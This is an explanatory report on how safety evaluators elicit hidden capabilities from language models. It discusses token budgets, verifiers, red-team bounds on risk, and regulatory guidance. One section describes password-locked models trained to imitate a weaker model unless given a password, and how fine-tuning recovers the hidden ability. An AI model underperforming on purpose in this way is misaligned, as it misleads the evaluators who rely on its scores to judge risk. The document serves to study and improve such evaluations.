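| The model already solves the task (ceiling) | Harder tasks of the same kind | Small on these tasks only |
| Post-training has absorbed the technique | Taking the technique away | Small for this technique |
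| Nobody tried the right method | Larger budget, stronger verifier, fresh context, light fine-tuning | Possibly large |

Partial credit helps to identify a floor, where a task is too hard for a model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined results from The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 milestones. AISI had given each model up to 100 million tokens, but the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview stopped rising before that point. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview leveled off after completing a high share of the milestones. A pass-or-fail score would have hidden much of this difference.

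A model can also score zero because its token budget was too small. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

If a model never solves a task in several hundred attempts, a few hundred more are unlikely to help much. But the model may still have most of the skill, because small errors can make almost every attempt at a long task fail. In that case, only partial credit or a shorter version of the task would show how close the model is.

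A tester can check whether post-training has absorbed a technique by preventing the model from using it. On school mathematics, for example, GPT-4o mini gained little from a step-by-step prompt because it already reasoned that way by default, but it did far worse when testers forced it to answer immediately. If neither prompting for the technique nor preventing it changes performance, the technique is probably irrelevant to the task.

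It is hardest to rule out that nobody tried the right method. One check is whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y(B)$ is the score at the full token budget $B$. This estimates how many points a tenfold larger budget would add at the current rate, and they called a curve flat if $g$ was below 1. A rise from 30.0% to 30.2% over the last doubling gives 0.7, which counts as flat, while a rise to 30.5% gives 1.7. In a single run of 100 tasks, one extra success would give 3.3, so the check needs repeated runs.

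A score that stays flat under one elicitation method can still rise under another. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. But when McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and counted the best one, the share of good answers rose by 14.2 points. Most of that gain came within three submissions, which probably explains why a larger budget added so little. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user would need a way to pick the best.

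A stronger verifier can also reveal a gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when models received no feedback and 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct. The larger gain shows what a perfect verifier could add, though real users rarely have one.

For long agent runs, testers can restart the model with a fresh context. They can also train a probe on the model's hidden states to look for information it isn't using, but on planning questions such a probe did not identify which failures extra help would fix.

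### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

The main objection to the inference is that failed prompts can't prove that a model lacks an ability. There are far too many reasonable prompts to try them all, and a single one that works would prove that the model has the ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately built models for which the inference is false. In their terms, a model *exhibits* an ability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the ability if it does so under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself, so asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not.

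A researcher studying what GPT-4 had learned might exclude the Blocksworld prompts that spelled out a general algorithm, but a safety tester should include any prompt that an attacker could write.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by training the models further without the password.

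On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade answers but no worked solutions, was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced correct solutions for the training to reward.

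These results make light fine-tuning a useful check. A handful of examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so a large jump in the score suggests the model already had the ability. The absence of a jump is weaker evidence that the ability is missing. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the hidden behavior into their models, so it may have been easier to reach than an ability that a real model fails to show. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from a weaker model also left scores well short of the full ability on some tasks, which is a problem if the tested model is better than any person who could write examples for it.

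The experiment does not show how often ordinary prompts miss real abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to stop clever prompts from unlocking their models, and they consider the models a poor test of prompting methods.

The usual reply to the objection is that safety decisions don't require proof about every possible prompt. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a *red team*, a group of testers who play the attacker, can stand in for real attackers if it has more labor and skill than they do. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more of both than the likely pool of lone terrorists. But no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, so a red team's results bound the risk only under current conditions, and testers have to repeat the work as methods improve.

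Simple arithmetic shows how tight such a bound is. If a share $r$ of competent teams would find a method that substantially raises the score, the chance that $n$ independent teams all fail is

$$(1-r)^n.$$

Three failures are weak evidence, because they would happen 12.5% of the time even if half of all teams could succeed. Eleven failures are stronger evidence, because they would happen only about 4% of the time if a quarter of teams could succeed. Repeated failures therefore suggest that modest effort is unlikely to succeed, provided they are independent. If one team builds three scaffolds that all lack the same tool, the three failures provide little more evidence than one.

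### The dispute over unused ability

The objection is more serious if deployed models hold a large reserve of unused ability, which researchers often call a *capability overhang*.

Those who believe models have large unelicited capabilities say that AI companies invest far more in scaling up models than in getting the most out of existing ones, and that even an hour spent learning prompting techniques still brings massive returns. They cite commercial coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code as evidence that scaffolding helps, and they give little weight to METR's modest results because building coding agents is not METR's business. They also argue that anyone who trusts evaluators' scores must believe that evaluators are better at elicitation than AI engineers are now or will be over the next several years.

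Skeptics point out that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% with a fuller setup. They add that METR's scaffolding improved GPT-4 much less than OpenAI's post-training did, and that METR's agents outperformed many commercial scaffolds of the time. They say it is not obvious that the best scaffold in three years would help more than waiting six months for a better model. Some of them are more open to the idea that models have latent capabilities that only further training can bring out, because the arrival of reasoning models showed that earlier models had them.

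The two sides therefore disagree less about retraining than about what prompts and scaffolds can do with fixed weights. The evidence suggests that the amount of untapped capability varies by task. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling an already large token budget added only 0.3 points. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, measured at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where agents can check their work, as in programming and cybersecurity, and less where feedback is weak.

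An elicitation gap can also appear where there was none before. In March 2026, AISI reported that extra budget had rarely changed its cybersecurity results until recently, because models lost track of their progress and recovered poorly from mistakes. Testers who found no gain from larger budgets were right about those models, but their finding did not hold for later ones.

Capability can also go unused because of a simple omission. A short note that a task was learnable tripled GPT-5.5's score on the prompt-writing task, with no change to the model.

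### A hypothetical null result

In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, a model solves 30% with a basic scaffold and 29%, 31% and 33% with three others. When the model gets 32 attempts per task with the basic scaffold, it solves 34% of the tasks at least once.

If pairs of runs disagree on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's reruns, noise alone could move the difference between two scaffolds by about 7 points in either direction. The best scaffold's 3-point advantage is therefore consistent with a true difference anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10.

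Even a perfect verifier could not score above 34% by choosing among the answers from the repeated attempts, so better voting or self-checking over the same samples could add at most 4 points.

The model's average score of 30% makes the room for improvement look larger than it is. The model never solved 66 of the 100 tasks, so it must be solving the other 34 about 88% of the time on average. The tasks are mostly near the floor or the ceiling, and few are in the range where a modest improvement would show. Giving partial credit on the 66 unsolved tasks would be more informative than testing a fourth scaffold.

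A model that gains little from 32 attempts per task might still gain from many more. Suppose it always solves 30 of 100 tasks and has a 0.2% chance per attempt on each of the other 70. It would solve about 34 tasks with 32 attempts at each, but about 65 with 350. If it instead had a reasonable chance on four of the 70 and none on the rest, it would still solve only 34 with 350 attempts. The tester can distinguish these cases by counting successes on the four extra tasks solved within 32 attempts. Each would probably have exactly one success in the first case and several in the second.

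| Conclusion | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Better selection among these 32 answers adds at most 4 points | Yes, for these tasks and this set-up |
| Scaffolds like these three add no more than about 10 points | Yes, tentatively |
| The elicitation gap is below 10 points | No, not without larger budgets, partial credit and light fine-tuning |
| The model cannot learn the unsolved tasks | No |
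| The next version will score about the same | No |

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that any agent score depends on the scaffold, tools, budget and grading used to produce it. Conclusions drawn from a score are therefore no longer supported once one of these changes in a way that matters. They also stop applying as soon as the model version changes, as the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on planning problems showed. Even if the weights stay the same, testers should repeat the test when a better public scaffold appears or cheaper tokens make larger budgets practical, which is probably every few months at the current pace.

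### How much effort evaluators recommend

Early guidance focused on why models fail. METR's example guidelines for testers (2024) separated *spurious* failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, from failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Under these guidelines, testers should fix every spurious failure they find. They may stop after addressing the five most important causes of failure on a set of practice tasks, even if new kinds keep appearing. They should then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team would try to prove them wrong.

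METR described these rules as informed guesses. It also suggested that testers try their procedure on a password-locked model to measure how often they find an ability they know it has. That rate is the main unknown when using repeated failures to estimate how likely it is that a model lacks an ability.

Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the tools and scaffolds they expect users to have. They must also give evaluation teams enough time and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most methods.

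Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with these requirements. The practices it lists include pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a flat pass@5 result leaves much more uncertainty than a flat pass@32 result.

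AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends that researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, try every prompting technique that could help, and report both negative and positive results. If other teams did the same, evaluators could count independent failures across teams. More recently, AISI has begun to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops solving harder tasks as its budget grows. This would help evaluators distinguish a real limit from a test that ended too early.

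Evaluators disagree about how much effort to put into elicitation. The European code calls for developers to match the elicitation abilities of likely attackers, while Redwood Research's argument requires a red team that is more capable than the attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes putting in more effort than an attacker would as probably too conservative and not a good use of resources. The best choice may depend on how far the measured score is below the danger level. If it is far below, matching the attackers is probably enough, but if it is close, a missed elicitation method could change the decision.

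None of this guidance gives a formula for sizing a safety margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping margins conservative. The European code sets no fixed margin, so developers can vary it by task, but they must justify it in a report and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

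Suppose the danger level in the hypothetical test is 50%, which is 20 points above the measured 30%. That margin comfortably covers the 10 points that similar scaffolds might add. It would not cover an attacker who can make 350 attempts at each task and reliably recognize a success, if the model has even a 0.2% chance per attempt on each unsolved task. The developer could justify the margin only after ruling out that case, and would have to test again before releasing a new version.
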